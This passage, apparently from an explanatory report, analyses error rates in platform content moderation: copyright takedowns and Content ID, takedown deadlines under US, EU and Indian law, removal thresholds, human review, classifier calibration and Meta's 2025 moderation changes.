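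Recall takes much more work to measure. If one in 1,000 of the posts that stayed up breaks the rules, finding 400 violations means reading about 400,000 posts, which would take one reviewer more than two years. The auditor could reduce this work by drawing more of the sample from posts that the classifier scored highly, then weighting the results to represent the whole platform. The sample would still need some low-scoring posts, since they include the violations that the classifier is worst at recognising.

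The labellers would need the rules that applied on the day of each decision, along with any surrounding conversation. A labeller who had only the general ban on nudity would wrongly approve removing the nurse's video, which the exception for health education permits. The labellers shouldn't know what the platform decided, or they may be inclined to agree with it.

Better definitions would help too. Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to define "fully automated" and "partly automated", and to check each report automatically for formatting errors before publication. They also support proposals to record separately whether a decision concerned a post or an account, and whether the material was AI-generated. Automatic checks could catch wrong language codes and missing fields, and a simple arithmetic check would have caught Snapchat's accuracy figure, but such checks couldn't establish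 whether a post broke the rules.

The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that EU law already requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit at least once a year and allows vetted researchers to apply for internal data. Davy finds that the first audits did little to address how to measure whether moderation works.

Researchers have had trouble getting even public data. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the European Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok and Meta failed to give researchers adequate access to information such as likes and comments. Public data wouldn't be enough to check removals, because a removed post is no longer public. Researchers would have to get the post from the platform's internal records, and the platform would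 have to keep it long enough for them to examine it.

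## Removal on notice: copyright claims, intimate images and deadlines

Many removals begin with a complaint from outside the platform, such as a record label's claim to a song or a woman's request to take down an intimate picture. Reviewers often can't settle these complaints by examining the post, because a video may not show who owns its soundtrack or whether the person in it agreed to its publication.

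Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, a site that promptly removes material after a copyright owner's notice is generally not liable for its users' infringement, so it can remove the material without judging the claim. The uploader can reply with a counter-notice, and the site can then restore the material unless the owner goes to court. Because removal comes first, even a false notice takes material down for a while. False notices mattered less when people wrote notices one at a time, but software now produces most of them.

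### How Content ID handles a match

Most copyright complaints on YouTube go through an automated system called Content ID instead of a legal notice. Suppose a wedding photographer uploads a video that includes 40 seconds of a pop song. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* and the company's transparency report describe what happens next.

1. The song's owner has already given YouTube a reference file, which is a copy of the recording. Content ID compares the photographer's video with its reference files and finds a match.
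2. The system automatically places a claim on the video. The owner has decided in advance whether a claim blocks the video, takes its advertising income or only tracks its views, and can choose differently for each country.
3. The photographer can accept the claim, edit out the song or dispute the claim, perhaps because she bought a licence. The owner reviews the dispute and has 30 days to answer. If the owner releases the claim or doesn't reply, she wins.
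4. If the owner upholds the claim, she can appeal. The owner then has seven days to release the claim or send a formal request to remove the video.
5. If YouTube removes the video, her account gets a copyright strike. She can still send a counter-notice, and if YouTube accepts it, the video returns unless the owner shows within 10 business days that it has gone to court.

In a copyright dispute, YouTube mostly passes messages between the claimant and the uploader, since it can't know who holds a licence. The claimant is therefore the first to judge the dispute.

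YouTube's Content ID system made 2.5 billion claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, which summarises YouTube's latest copyright report. Only 4,454 rights holders used the system, but it accounted for more than 99% of copyright actions on the site. In over 90% of claims, the rights holder took the advertising income and left the video up, so an uploader who receives a mistaken claim usually loses income but keeps the video online.

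### Why few disputes don't mean few mistakes

Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of the 2025 claims, or 0.51%, and won 67% of those disputes. That makes about 8.7 million successful disputes, or 0.35% of all claims. As with appeals, though, this leaves out everyone who accepts a wrong claim, so the true error rate could be far higher:

| Share of wrongly claimed uploaders who dispute and win | Wrong claims in 2025 | Share of all claims |
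|---|---|---|
| All | 8.7 million | 0.35% |
| 1 in 10 | 87 million | 3.5% |
| 1 in 50 | 433 million | 17% |

Video makers can have good reasons to accept a wrong claim. Many videos earn nothing, so their makers lose nothing when somebody else takes the advertising income. Editing out a song may be quicker than disputing the claim. People who make a living from YouTube have more to lose, but they are also more afraid of a strike. Pixel Envy's *YouTube’s Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online* quotes EFF research, which found that video makers give up income and repeatedly edit lawful work to avoid risking their accounts.

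Uploaders also tend to give up after a copyright owner rejects their dispute. According to YouTube, owners rejected about 1.4 million disputes in the second half of 2023, and uploaders appealed only 6% of those rejections. In 2025, uploaders who appealed won 75% of the time. Some of those who gave up would presumably have won too, although uploaders with the strongest cases were probably the most likely to appeal.

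The table counts every successful dispute as a wrong claim, but some of those claims were probably correct. A copyright owner may let a correct claim on a wedding video lapse because pursuing it isn't worth the effort. The dispute figures therefore can't establish how often Content ID is wrong.

### Testing the system with known files

A more direct method is to upload videos whose copyright status is known. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand and kept them private so that only YouTube's Content ID system would examine them. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have caught. The researchers found the matching technology advanced and blamed the wrong claims on copyright trolls, who claim rights they don't have.

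The 45% is the false positive rate for the videos the researchers chose, not the share of all claims that are wrong. Suppose a million uploads include 500,000 with protected material and 10,000 with material that resembles the test videos nobody should claim. At the measured rates, Content ID would make 275,000 correct claims and 4,500 wrong ones, so 1.6% of its claims would be wrong. If 100,000 uploads resembled those test videos, the share of wrong claims would be 14%.

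A bad reference file causes many wrong claims at once. YouTube describes a news channel that uploaded a broadcast containing NASA's footage of a Mars rover, which is in the public domain. Content ID then made claims against other channels that had used the footage, including NASA's own. The matches were accurate, but the news channel didn't own the footage, so a better matching program would not have prevented the claims.

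YouTube limits access to Content ID partly for this reason. Anyone can request a removal through its public web form. In 2025, YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of those requests to be likely false claims of ownership, more than ten times the rate for its other removal tools. Some senders impersonate a celebrity or company, while others want to remove a competitor's video or hide criticism. YouTube says it closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to abuse its copyright tools.

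The 6% includes only the abuse that reviewers recognised. Restricting access also has drawbacks. Bechtold and colleagues found that Content ID protected major labels more effectively than independent ones, and attributed the imbalances mainly to YouTube's access policies. Opening the system to everybody would help small musicians, but it would also let impersonators claim thousands of videos from one file.

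### What people found when they checked the bots' notices

The best-known study of automated copyright notices is old, but few others have checked individual notices by hand. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) randomly sampled 1,826 removal requests from the more than 108 million that Lumen, a public archive, received over six months in 2013. Nearly all of them asked Google to remove links from its search results, and all appeared to be automated.

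The researchers and a team of law students compared the material behind each link with the work it supposedly copied, and looked for legal problems. They had doubts about nearly 30% of the requests. In 4.2%, the material clearly didn't match the work. One request on behalf of the singer Usher targeted a film called *House of Usher*. Another 15% or so didn't properly identify the work or the material, and about 7% raised a fair use question. Fair use is the US rule that permits some copying for purposes such as criticism and parody.

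Copyright owners' supporters objected strongly. Madigan and Hartline (2016), in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, argued that the study's sample was tiny, that a possible fair-use defence doesn't make a notice improper, and that its findings don't cover sites where users post their own material. They also noted that Google complied with 97.5% of requests.

The objection about sample size is weak, because a random sample of 1,826 gives a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points however many requests there are in total. Google's compliance rate doesn't prove much either, because a company that risks liability for refusing will comply with many doubtful requests. But Madigan and Hartline are right about fair use and about the focus on search. A removed search link leaves the page itself online, and the study can't be used to estimate errors on YouTube or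 Facebook.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 Report*, published in 2020, adds that a few careless senders may have caused many of the problems. One sender sent almost 78% of the requests aimed at file-sharing services that had already closed. A mismatched request could also target a pirated copy of another work by the same owner, a clerical error that would not harm any legitimate user. The 4.2% figure is therefore better evidence of wrongful requests than the 30% figure, but it still implies about 4.5 million mismatched requests in six months.

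The study may also have missed some bad requests. In about a quarter of cases the reviewers couldn't examine the material, often because it had disappeared, and they assumed those requests were valid unless something else suggested otherwise. Google helped fund the research and benefits from evidence that the notices it receives are unreliable, but the researchers say the company had no influence on the methods or results.

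Notices written by people were no better. In a second sample, of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, most senders were individuals and small businesses. Serious doubts arose about 70% of the requests. One person had sent more than half of all the requests in the sample, but without them the doubtful share was still 37%.

### Five billion links in a year

Software now sends these notices on a much larger scale. Copyright owners reported more than five billion links to Google Search in 2025, or about 14 million a day, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. If each reviewer decided 700 items a day, reading them all would take 20,000 reviewers working every day of the year. One company, Link-Busters, reported 3.2 billion links, mostly for book publishers.

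Google removed about 54% of the reported links. Another 35% weren't in its index yet, so it put them on a list to keep them out of future results. About 8% were duplicates, and Google took no action on roughly 3%, or 150 million links.

The 3% counts only the problems that Google noticed, so it is not an error rate. TorrentFreak says Google usually recognises mistaken requests against well-known sites, such as Wikipedia or the *New York Times*. A mistaken request against a small blog is more likely to succeed. Link-Busters has a good record, largely because it concentrates on a narrow set of pirate libraries, so the average sender may be considerably less accurate than the average request.

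A single dishonest sender can also produce most of the notices a company receives. Google's Brian Carver told a Copyright Office hearing in April 2019 that in one week of June 2018, after one sender automated the process, more than half of the DMCA notices Google received were fraudulent, counting only the fraud it detected.

US law does little to discourage careless takedown notices. Senders are liable only for knowingly misrepresenting that material infringes copyright, and courts have held that a sender who believed the claim isn't liable, even if the mistake was unreasonable. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, told the Copyright Office that false notices are "incredibly rare", and other copyright owners fear endless lawsuits if honest mistakes become punishable. The office mentioned a middle course of making senders liable for reckless disregard of a notice's accuracy. That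 standard seems well suited to bots, because it would protect a publisher that checked a sample of its bot's notices and corrected the errors, but not one that ignored repeated warnings that its bot was wrongly reporting dictionaries.

### One hour, three hours, two days

Copyright law asks sites to act promptly but doesn't give them a fixed number of hours. Newer laws on other material do.

| | Who can start the clock | Time to remove |
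|---|---|---|
| US, intimate images | The person shown, or someone acting for them | 48 hours |
| EU, terrorist content | A national authority | 1 hour |
| India, unlawful content | A court or competent authority | 3 hours |

The US deadline comes from the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the law covers sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated fakes. A platform must remove the image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, and a statement that the requester believes in good faith that it was published without consent.

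The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has enforced the removal duty since May 19, 2026 (FTC, 2026). It opened a website for complaints and sent warning letters to companies, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*. A platform that fails to comply can face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

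The EU's one-hour rule has applied since June 2022. A national authority triggers it by sending a platform a removal order, and normally has to contact the platform 12 hours before the first one. A company that systematically fails to comply can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The platform must keep the removed material for six months, so it can restore a post if the order turns out to be wrong.

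India shortened its limit for removing flagged content from 36 hours to three on February 20, 2026. Onmanorama's *India tightens rules on AI content, orders 3-hour takedown of flagged posts* (2026) explains that the period begins when a competent authority or court flags the material. *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) reports that the shorter limits apply to all content, not just AI-generated posts, although the government presented the change mainly as a response to deepfakes.

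The one-hour and three-hour limits leave a platform almost no time for review, but an official has at least examined the material before the time limit begins. The accuracy of these removals depends on how careful and independent that official is. SabrangIndia's *Synthetic Content, Three-Hour Compliance and the Risk of Over-Removal* points out that India's amendments also expanded administrative powers to order removals, which raises the risk that officials will use them to remove criticism. The American law gives the platform more time, but the platform may be the first to check whether a request is genuine.

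### When removal is always the safe choice

The Take It Down Act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith. The law firm Latham & Watkins therefore advises companies to err on the side of removal unless an image is clearly lawful.

A rough calculation shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose a platform expects a penalty for one in every 1,000 genuine requests it refuses, which makes the expected penalty about $53 per refusal. Suppose also that wrongly removing an image costs the platform $1 in lost advertising and complaints. Removing the image is cheaper whenever the chance that the request is genuine exceeds

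cost of a wrongful removal ÷ (cost of a wrongful removal + expected penalty) = 1 ÷ 54, or about 2%.

The platform would remove an image even if it thought the request was 95% likely to be false. It would also have little reason to investigate. If 90% of requests are genuine, removing everything costs an average of 10 cents per request in wrongful removals, while five minutes of a reviewer's time at $20 an hour costs $1.67.

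Real companies care about more than this. The FTC also penalises a failure to "reasonably comply", according to ZwillGen, another law firm. An honest mistake after careful review might therefore not lead to a penalty. But a platform that refuses a request has to rely on the agency's judgement, whereas one that removes the image in good faith is safe.

A flood of requests makes careful review harder still. Suppose a team working around the clock can review 1,000 requests a day, and a bot sends 10,000 in a few minutes. The team could review 2,000 of them within a 48-hour limit, but only 125 within a three-hour limit. The platform would then have to remove the content named in the remaining requests without review, or risk a penalty for each genuine request it missed. Ignoring the whole batch would carry the same risk and would also harm real victims, whose requests would be mixed in with the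 bot's.

### Why two days can still be too slow

The case for a deadline is strongest for the intimate images the American law covers. A faked nude of a schoolgirl can reach most of her class within hours, so even a correct decision a week later would do little for her. Supporters of the Act often cited a 14-year-old Texas girl whose faked nudes stayed on Snapchat for months, until a senator's office contacted the company. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the Act gives people, especially children, recourse against exploitation and extortion.

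The two mistakes also differ in how easily a platform can reverse them. If it wrongly removes a picture that an adult performer chose to publish, it can restore the picture two days later, and she loses two days' income. If it wrongly leaves the girl's picture up, it can't make her classmates forget what they saw. This justifies acting on requests that are quite likely to be false, provided the platform later restores the lawful pictures.

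The Act doesn't require that second step and has no equivalent of the DMCA's counter-notice. Civil-liberties groups opposed the removal system partly for this reason. They also warned that people would use it against lawful material, including journalism and consensual adult images. The law is too new for anyone to know how often that happens, but YouTube's web form is a discouraging precedent. The Copyright Office describes reputation-management firms that copied unwelcome news stories to fake websites, backdated the copies and then reported the originals as infringing. A false claim about an intimate image would take less work, because the sender wouldn't need to create a backdated copy.

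Some of this abuse should be easy to stop, because a request against a newspaper article with no intimate picture falls outside the law, and software can check for nudity in seconds. A person would still need to review unclear pictures, but the check would protect most journalism without delaying removal for many genuine victims.

It wouldn't protect the adult performer, because her picture really is intimate and nothing in it shows whether she consented. The platform would have to hide the picture first and then ask her. Copying the DMCA's procedure exactly would be dangerous, because it can give the complainant's name and contact details to the uploader, who in a genuine case may be an abusive former partner. The platform could instead keep those details private, ask the uploader for evidence of consent and have a person decide whether to restore the picture. The FTC's *Take It Down Act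 enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests giving each complainant a report number and status updates. Platforms could offer the same to the person whose picture they removed.

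## What error rate is acceptable

In the Take It Down Act example, the cheapest option for the platform was to remove any image if the request against it had more than a 2% chance of being genuine. That threshold reflected only the platform's own costs. The same calculation can include harm to other people, especially those who lose legitimate posts and those harmed by abusive ones. Nobody can look up figures for these harms, but the calculation shows how much worse one mistake must be than the other to justify a given threshold.

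### The threshold for removal

Suppose a wrongful removal costs A, a miss costs B, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a post has a probability p of breaking the rules, removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, because the platform is wrong whenever the post is legitimate. Leaving it up has an expected cost of p × B. Removal is the better choice when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × A, which works out as

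p > A ÷ (A + B).

If deleting a legitimate political joke is nine times as bad as leaving up one that breaks the rules, the threshold for removal is 9 ÷ 10, or 90%. If missing an image of child abuse is 99 times as bad as removing an innocent family photograph, the threshold is 1 ÷ 100, or 1%. A platform using the 1% threshold would remove some pictures that were almost certainly innocent, which would be justified if the 99-to-1 weighting were correct.

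Even for child abuse imagery, a low threshold has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. In *Governing Online Speech*, the legal scholar Douek (2021) describes a tool from the internet company Cloudflare that compares its customers' uploads with known abuse images. Cloudflare worried that too many false matches would waste limited resources and overwhelm the people who handle reports, so it let each customer choose how close a match had to be. Amazon's million unusable reports to NCMEC suggest the worry was justified. Investigators' wasted time belongs in A, along with the harm to the family.

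The threshold is the minimum certainty needed to remove a post, while precision is an average over all removals. Facebook's precision is about 91%, so if half of its removals were 99% certain, the other half would average only 83%. By removing those less certain posts, Meta would be treating a wrongful removal as at most about five times as bad as a missed violation.

### Which posts people should decide

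Now add human review, which costs R per post and, for the moment, always gives the right answer. Review is better than leaving a post up when p × B is more than R, and better than removing it when (1 − p) × A is more than R. People should therefore see the posts for which

R ÷ B < p < 1 − (R ÷ A).

If A and B are both 10 and R is 1, people should decide everything between 10% and 90%, while software removes everything above that range and leaves up everything below it. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arrangement in a simulation of medical diagnosis.

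R includes a reviewer's wages and the value of whatever else the reviewer could have decided in that time, so it rises when the queue grows. If a shortage of reviewer time raises R to 3, people should review only posts with a 30% to 70% chance of violating. If R reaches 5, software can decide every post, because its expected loss is only 5 even when the chance of a violation is 50%.

Suppose software flags 100,000 posts, with scores spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and reviewers can decide 80,000. Then a flood of new posts doubles the number flagged.

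| | Before the flood | During the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Posts that people decide | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Scores that go to people | 10–90% | 30–70% |
| Violating posts that software leaves up | 500 | 9,000 |
| Legitimate posts that software removes | 500 | 9,000 |

Doubling the number of posts produces 18 times as many of each mistake. The larger volume accounts for a factor of two, and the narrower band of scores sent to reviewers accounts for a factor of nine. The software is no worse and the reviewers are just as busy, but the software now decides posts that it used to pass on to them. Real scores cluster near zero instead of spreading evenly, so a real platform would get different numbers, but it would still make more mistakes in both directions.

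Reviewers' mistakes also narrow the band. If reviewers are wrong about one post in ten, each review adds an expected loss of 1 to R, and the original band shrinks from 10–90% to 20–80%.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows that when review capacity is fixed and both mistakes are equally bad, people should review the posts scored closest to 50%. When one mistake is worse, human review prevents the most harm near the removal threshold, which is 90% for the political joke and 1% for the abuse image. Reviewers in the Twitter study instead started with the highest scores because the software removed nothing by itself. Once software removes the near-certain violations, reviewers who read them mostly confirm its decisions.

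Some systems use only an upper or a lower threshold. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) describes software that removes the clearest violations among reported posts and passes the rest to people. For new uploads, it skips the posts that are almost certainly harmless. Platforms must also choose thresholds for many queues and countries at once. *QUEST* (2021), a simulator of moderation queues, lets staff test a new threshold before they use it.

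### A score of 90% has to mean 90%

This assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of posts scored at 90% break the rules. Many models are overconfident. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. All six general-purpose models in the main comparison were more confident than their accuracy justified. They also made very different mistakes. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 85% of the harmless items, while another, OLMo-2-7B, missed 54% of the harmful ones.

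Overconfidence matters most near the edges of the band. Cui and colleagues give an example of two equally accurate classifiers. One scores its wrongly flagged item at 70% and the other at 80%. If a platform removed everything above 75%, a person would catch the first mistake but not the second.

One remedy, temperature scaling, divides the model's log-odds by a single number chosen on labelled examples. If that number is 2, a post's score of 99% becomes about 91%, while 50% stays the same. A platform that removes posts above 95% would then send the post to a reviewer. In Hu's tests, the method cut the calibration error of the general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It doesn't change which posts score higher than others, so it can't help a model that is often more confident when it is wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a second classifier to estimate how likely the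 first model is to be right.

A classifier calibrated on a test set can also be miscalibrated on a live platform, where violations are much rarer. Suppose it gives an item a 90% probability of being harmful, and this is correct for a test set in which half of the items are harmful. If only 1% of items on the platform are harmful, the same evidence justifies a probability of about 8%.

The rarity of harmful posts also affects which model a platform should choose. In Hu's tests, Gemma-2-9B flagged 27% of harmless items and missed 7.5% of harmful ones, while GPT-5.4 mini flagged about 10% and missed 19%. On the balanced test set, Gemma is the better choice if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1% of posts are harmful and the error rates stay the same, a miss has to be about 146 times as bad for Gemma to be the better choice.

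### One mistake in a thousand posts

A tiny error rate can still affect most active users. If a platform wrongly removes 0.1% of legitimate posts, someone who publishes 1,000 a year has a chance of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

of losing at least one, if the errors are independent. Someone who posts ten times a year has a 1% chance. To keep the frequent poster's risk below 5% a year, the platform would have to limit wrongful removals to about one in 20,000 legitimate posts. Meta's estimated rate, at most about one in 3,800 items, would put that risk at up to 23%.

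The number of mistakes also grows with the platform. The technology writer Masnick points out in *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* that people were uploading 350 million photos a day to Facebook. Moderating them with 99.9% accuracy would still mean 350,000 mistakes a day.

Errors usually aren't independent, though, because software tends to misread the same kinds of post repeatedly. An average error rate that is acceptable overall can therefore be unacceptable for particular users. Suppose that each user posts 1,000 times a year and all the mistakes fall on 5% of users. Those users would lose an average of 20 posts a year and everybody else would lose none. This makes account penalties much more dangerous. If three strikes within 90 days closed an account, independent errors would close the accounts of about one in 500 of these frequent posters in any 90-day period, while concentrated errors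 would close about 87% of the accounts in the affected 5%.

### Meta asks for more confidence

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive announced in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (Zuckerberg, 2025) that the company's filters would focus on illegal and high-severity violations, and that Meta would act on lesser ones only after someone reported them. Meta would also set a much higher confidence threshold for filters to remove content. Zuckerberg called this "a tradeoff" that would catch "less bad stuff" but remove fewer innocent people's posts and accounts.

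According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. Meta switched off systems that made too many mistakes, raised thresholds, and sometimes required several layers of review. It reported that mistakes in the US had halved by the end of March, before the fall of more than 75% that it announced in August. It kept hiding bullying from teenagers without waiting for user reports, which makes sense if undetected bullying does them more harm.

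The R Street Institute, a think tank, called the halving startling. EFF welcomed Meta's admission that automation had caused many mistakes and hoped the lighter approach would extend beyond contentious US politics to everyone.

A platform can halve its mistakes by removing half as much. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta's removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, and its removals for bullying fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. Meta had also dropped some of its rules on immigration and gender, so some posts it used to remove no longer broke any rule.

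Suppose a platform makes 10 million removals and 15% of them are wrong. If it had left up a random half of those posts, it would have spared 750,000 legitimate posts and left up 4.25 million violating ones, nearly six for every legitimate post saved. Raising the confidence threshold for removal should do better. If the platform drops the 5 million least certain removals, and a quarter of those were wrong, it leaves up three violating posts for each legitimate one it saves. This is worthwhile only if wrongly removing a post is more than three times as bad as leaving up a violating one.

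Meta reported that prevalence, the share of views that went to violating content, stayed about the same for most rules. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content on Facebook changed much more:

| Period | Share of views | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
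| January–March 2025 | about 0.09% | More people shared it, and Meta was reducing mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | New training and workflows changed how reviewers labelled samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Meta adjusted its detection software |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta also attributed a rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its effort to reduce mistakes, and then took steps to limit the rise. The share of views roughly tripled in 18 months, but the new labelling may explain much of that increase. There probably was a trade-off for this kind of content, although the figures can't show how large it was.

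Outside evidence comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that wants Meta to reverse the change. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) describes its study of nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress, covering six months before the change and six months after. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* gives the totals, from which the rates follow:

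| | Before | After | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | | |
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | over 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Threats rose fourfold, which made headlines, but comments of all kinds also rose to two and a half times their earlier number. Meta had started recommending political posts again, which probably brought these politicians many more readers. Per comment, threats and hate rose by about 70% and bullying didn't rise. Language models classified the comments with about 79% accuracy, so the exact counts are doubtful. The study has no comparison group that kept the old moderation, so political events could also explain some of the increase.

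Meta answered that the prevalence of hate speech had been stable throughout 2025. Both findings could be true, because comments on 100 politicians' posts are a tiny share of what people see on Facebook. But a stable company-wide average doesn't help a politician who gets four times as many threats.

User reports made up for very little of the lost detection. According to Ynetnews, automatic removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million in the six months after the change, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. The missing 17.8 million include wrongful removals and posts the new rules allow, so user reports did not need to replace all of them.

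Reporting also works only if the platform acts on it. In January and February 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil-rights group, reported 150 Instagram accounts and 103 posts that it considered hateful or extremist, according to Israel National News. The Forward says Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and 8 of the posts. The group chose and judged these cases itself, so Instagram may have had grounds to leave some up.

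Meta was right to vary its approach by rule, and a high threshold suits ordinary insults. But ASIS International, a security professionals' association, lists violence and incitement among the areas where Meta cut back proactive detection. Waiting for reports is a poor way to handle threats, because missing one can do so much harm.

### Whether one user's loss can pay for another's safety

Douek argues that large platforms will inevitably make mistakes at their scale, so they have to decide which mistakes they prefer and how many to accept, rather than treat each post as a separate question of right and wrong. When Facebook banned advertisements for medical masks in March 2020, its software blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals and still let some scammers through. Douek would ask what error rates are tolerable for such a ban, and whether it should err towards blocking volunteers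 or missing scammers, rather than criticize either failure on its own.

The other half of Douek's case is proportionality, which requires stronger reasons for harsher restrictions and favours milder ones where they work. Suppose wrongly removing a post is nine times as bad as missing a violation, and that a warning label does a tenth as much harm to a legitimate post as removal but prevents half the harm of a violating one. The platform should then label posts that are between about 64% and 94% likely to violate its rules, and remove only those above 94%. Without the label, it would start removing posts at 90%.

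Platforms can also use error rates as an excuse. Before a 2020 protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin, users reported a militia's Facebook event 455 times, 66% of all event reports that day. Facebook left it up, and Zuckerberg called this an operational mistake. Douek uses the case to argue that outsiders need real information about a system before they accept its errors as reasonable. If a platform can't reduce errors on a service such as livestreaming to a tolerable level, it might have to offer that service less widely.

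Masnick is more pessimistic and argues that moderation at scale is impossible to do well. People usually object when their posts are removed, many decisions depend on judgement, and even a small error rate produces a huge number of mistakes. At a conference he helped run, moderation specialists considered eight cases and weren't unanimous on any. He adds that this is no reason to give up or to think that companies can't improve. His argument is convincing against anyone who demands perfection, but it doesn't help with choosing between error rates of 1% and 0.01%.

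Some legal thinkers reject weighing one person's speech against another's safety. Justice Antonin Scalia compared such balancing to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Douek discusses the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that balancing a right against other interests denies it, and the scholar John Hart Ely, who read American free-speech law as allowing no false positives.

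Scalia's comparison is a fair warning against false precision, but a platform still has to weigh wrongful removals against misses. If it removes posts at 90% confidence, it treats a wrongful removal as nine times as bad as a miss, even if nobody there has thought about it, and if it removes nothing, it treats misses as harmless.

Dworkin's objection is harder to answer, because the formula adds up harms across people. It could justify repeatedly silencing the same few users if enough others gained a little each time. Douek replies that courts also make mistakes, and that rules such as the burden of proof determine who suffers from them. That is true, but a court normally hears the defendant before it punishes anyone, while software often removes a post before its author can object. A platform could meet part of the objection by setting limits that no overall benefit can override, such as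 requiring human review before an account is closed, or a minimum precision for every rule and language.

Gillespie (2020), in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, questions whether platforms' size justifies automating moderation, and doubts that they should automate it even if they could do so effectively. One alternative would be to insist on smaller platforms. Douek replies that people would still post as much in total, so somebody would still have to moderate those posts. York and McSherry have become resigned to automation. In 2020 they argued that it must be temporary, but their July 2026 article, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, asks for accountability to keep pace with it.

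Victims of abuse have a strong case for accepting more wrongful removals. The Center for Countering Digital Hate argues that threats and harassment are pushing leaders and ordinary Americans out of public life. Zuckerberg made a similar point in 2019, saying that rules against intimidation protect speech because frightened people silence themselves. On this view, a missed threat can silence people as well as endanger them, so concern for free expression doesn't automatically favour a high threshold for removal.

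Many of these harms are also permanent, whereas a platform can restore a post. If a quick and reliable appeal reduced the harm of a wrongful removal from nine times that of a miss to three times, the threshold for removal would fall from 90% to 75%. A platform that wants to remove more posts on weaker evidence should therefore improve its appeals process first. Wrongful removals can also hurt victims, as when software deletes a woman's post because it quotes the threat she received.

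### What the EU's highest court requires of upload filters

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes sharing sites directly liable for infringing uploads unless, among other things, they make best efforts to keep out works that rights holders have identified. Poland asked the EU's highest court to annul that duty, arguing that sites could comply only by automatically filtering every upload, which would block lawful material.

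The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022) accepted much of Poland's description but rejected its claim. Large sites do in practice need automatic filters, and filters restrict freedom of expression. The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) notes that the court saw no valid alternative to them at present. It upheld the duty because the directive also protects users. In particular:

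- The directive rules out measures that filter and block lawful uploads.
- Users may post parody and pastiche, and sites must tell them about such exceptions.
- Sites are liable only if rights holders have given them the relevant and necessary information.
- Sites don't have to block material if they would need to make an independent assessment of its lawfulness.
- Users can challenge a wrongful block.

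The court also said that a filter that "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content", and so could block lawful communications, would violate freedom of expression. IPPT's *CJEU* (2022) reproduces this passage and includes the court's explanation that the two are difficult to tell apart because copyright exceptions differ between EU countries and some works are in the public domain in one country but not another.

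The court gave no error rate for "adequately". Taken literally, the ban on blocking lawful uploads would require zero false positives, which no filter can guarantee. But a right to challenge wrongful blocks would be pointless if they never happened, so the ruling must allow for some. On the most workable reading, software may block an upload by itself only when the infringement is obvious, such as a complete copy of a film. A review that includes a clip of the film should stay up unless a person finds that it infringes.

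In the formula, that means a high threshold for automatic blocking, even though rights holders will lose some money to copies that go unblocked. YouTube's Content ID wrongly flagged 45% of the test videos it should have left alone. It would probably have trouble meeting this standard if it blocked every match, but it mostly redirects the advertising income instead.

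## Who bears the errors, and whether appeals correct them

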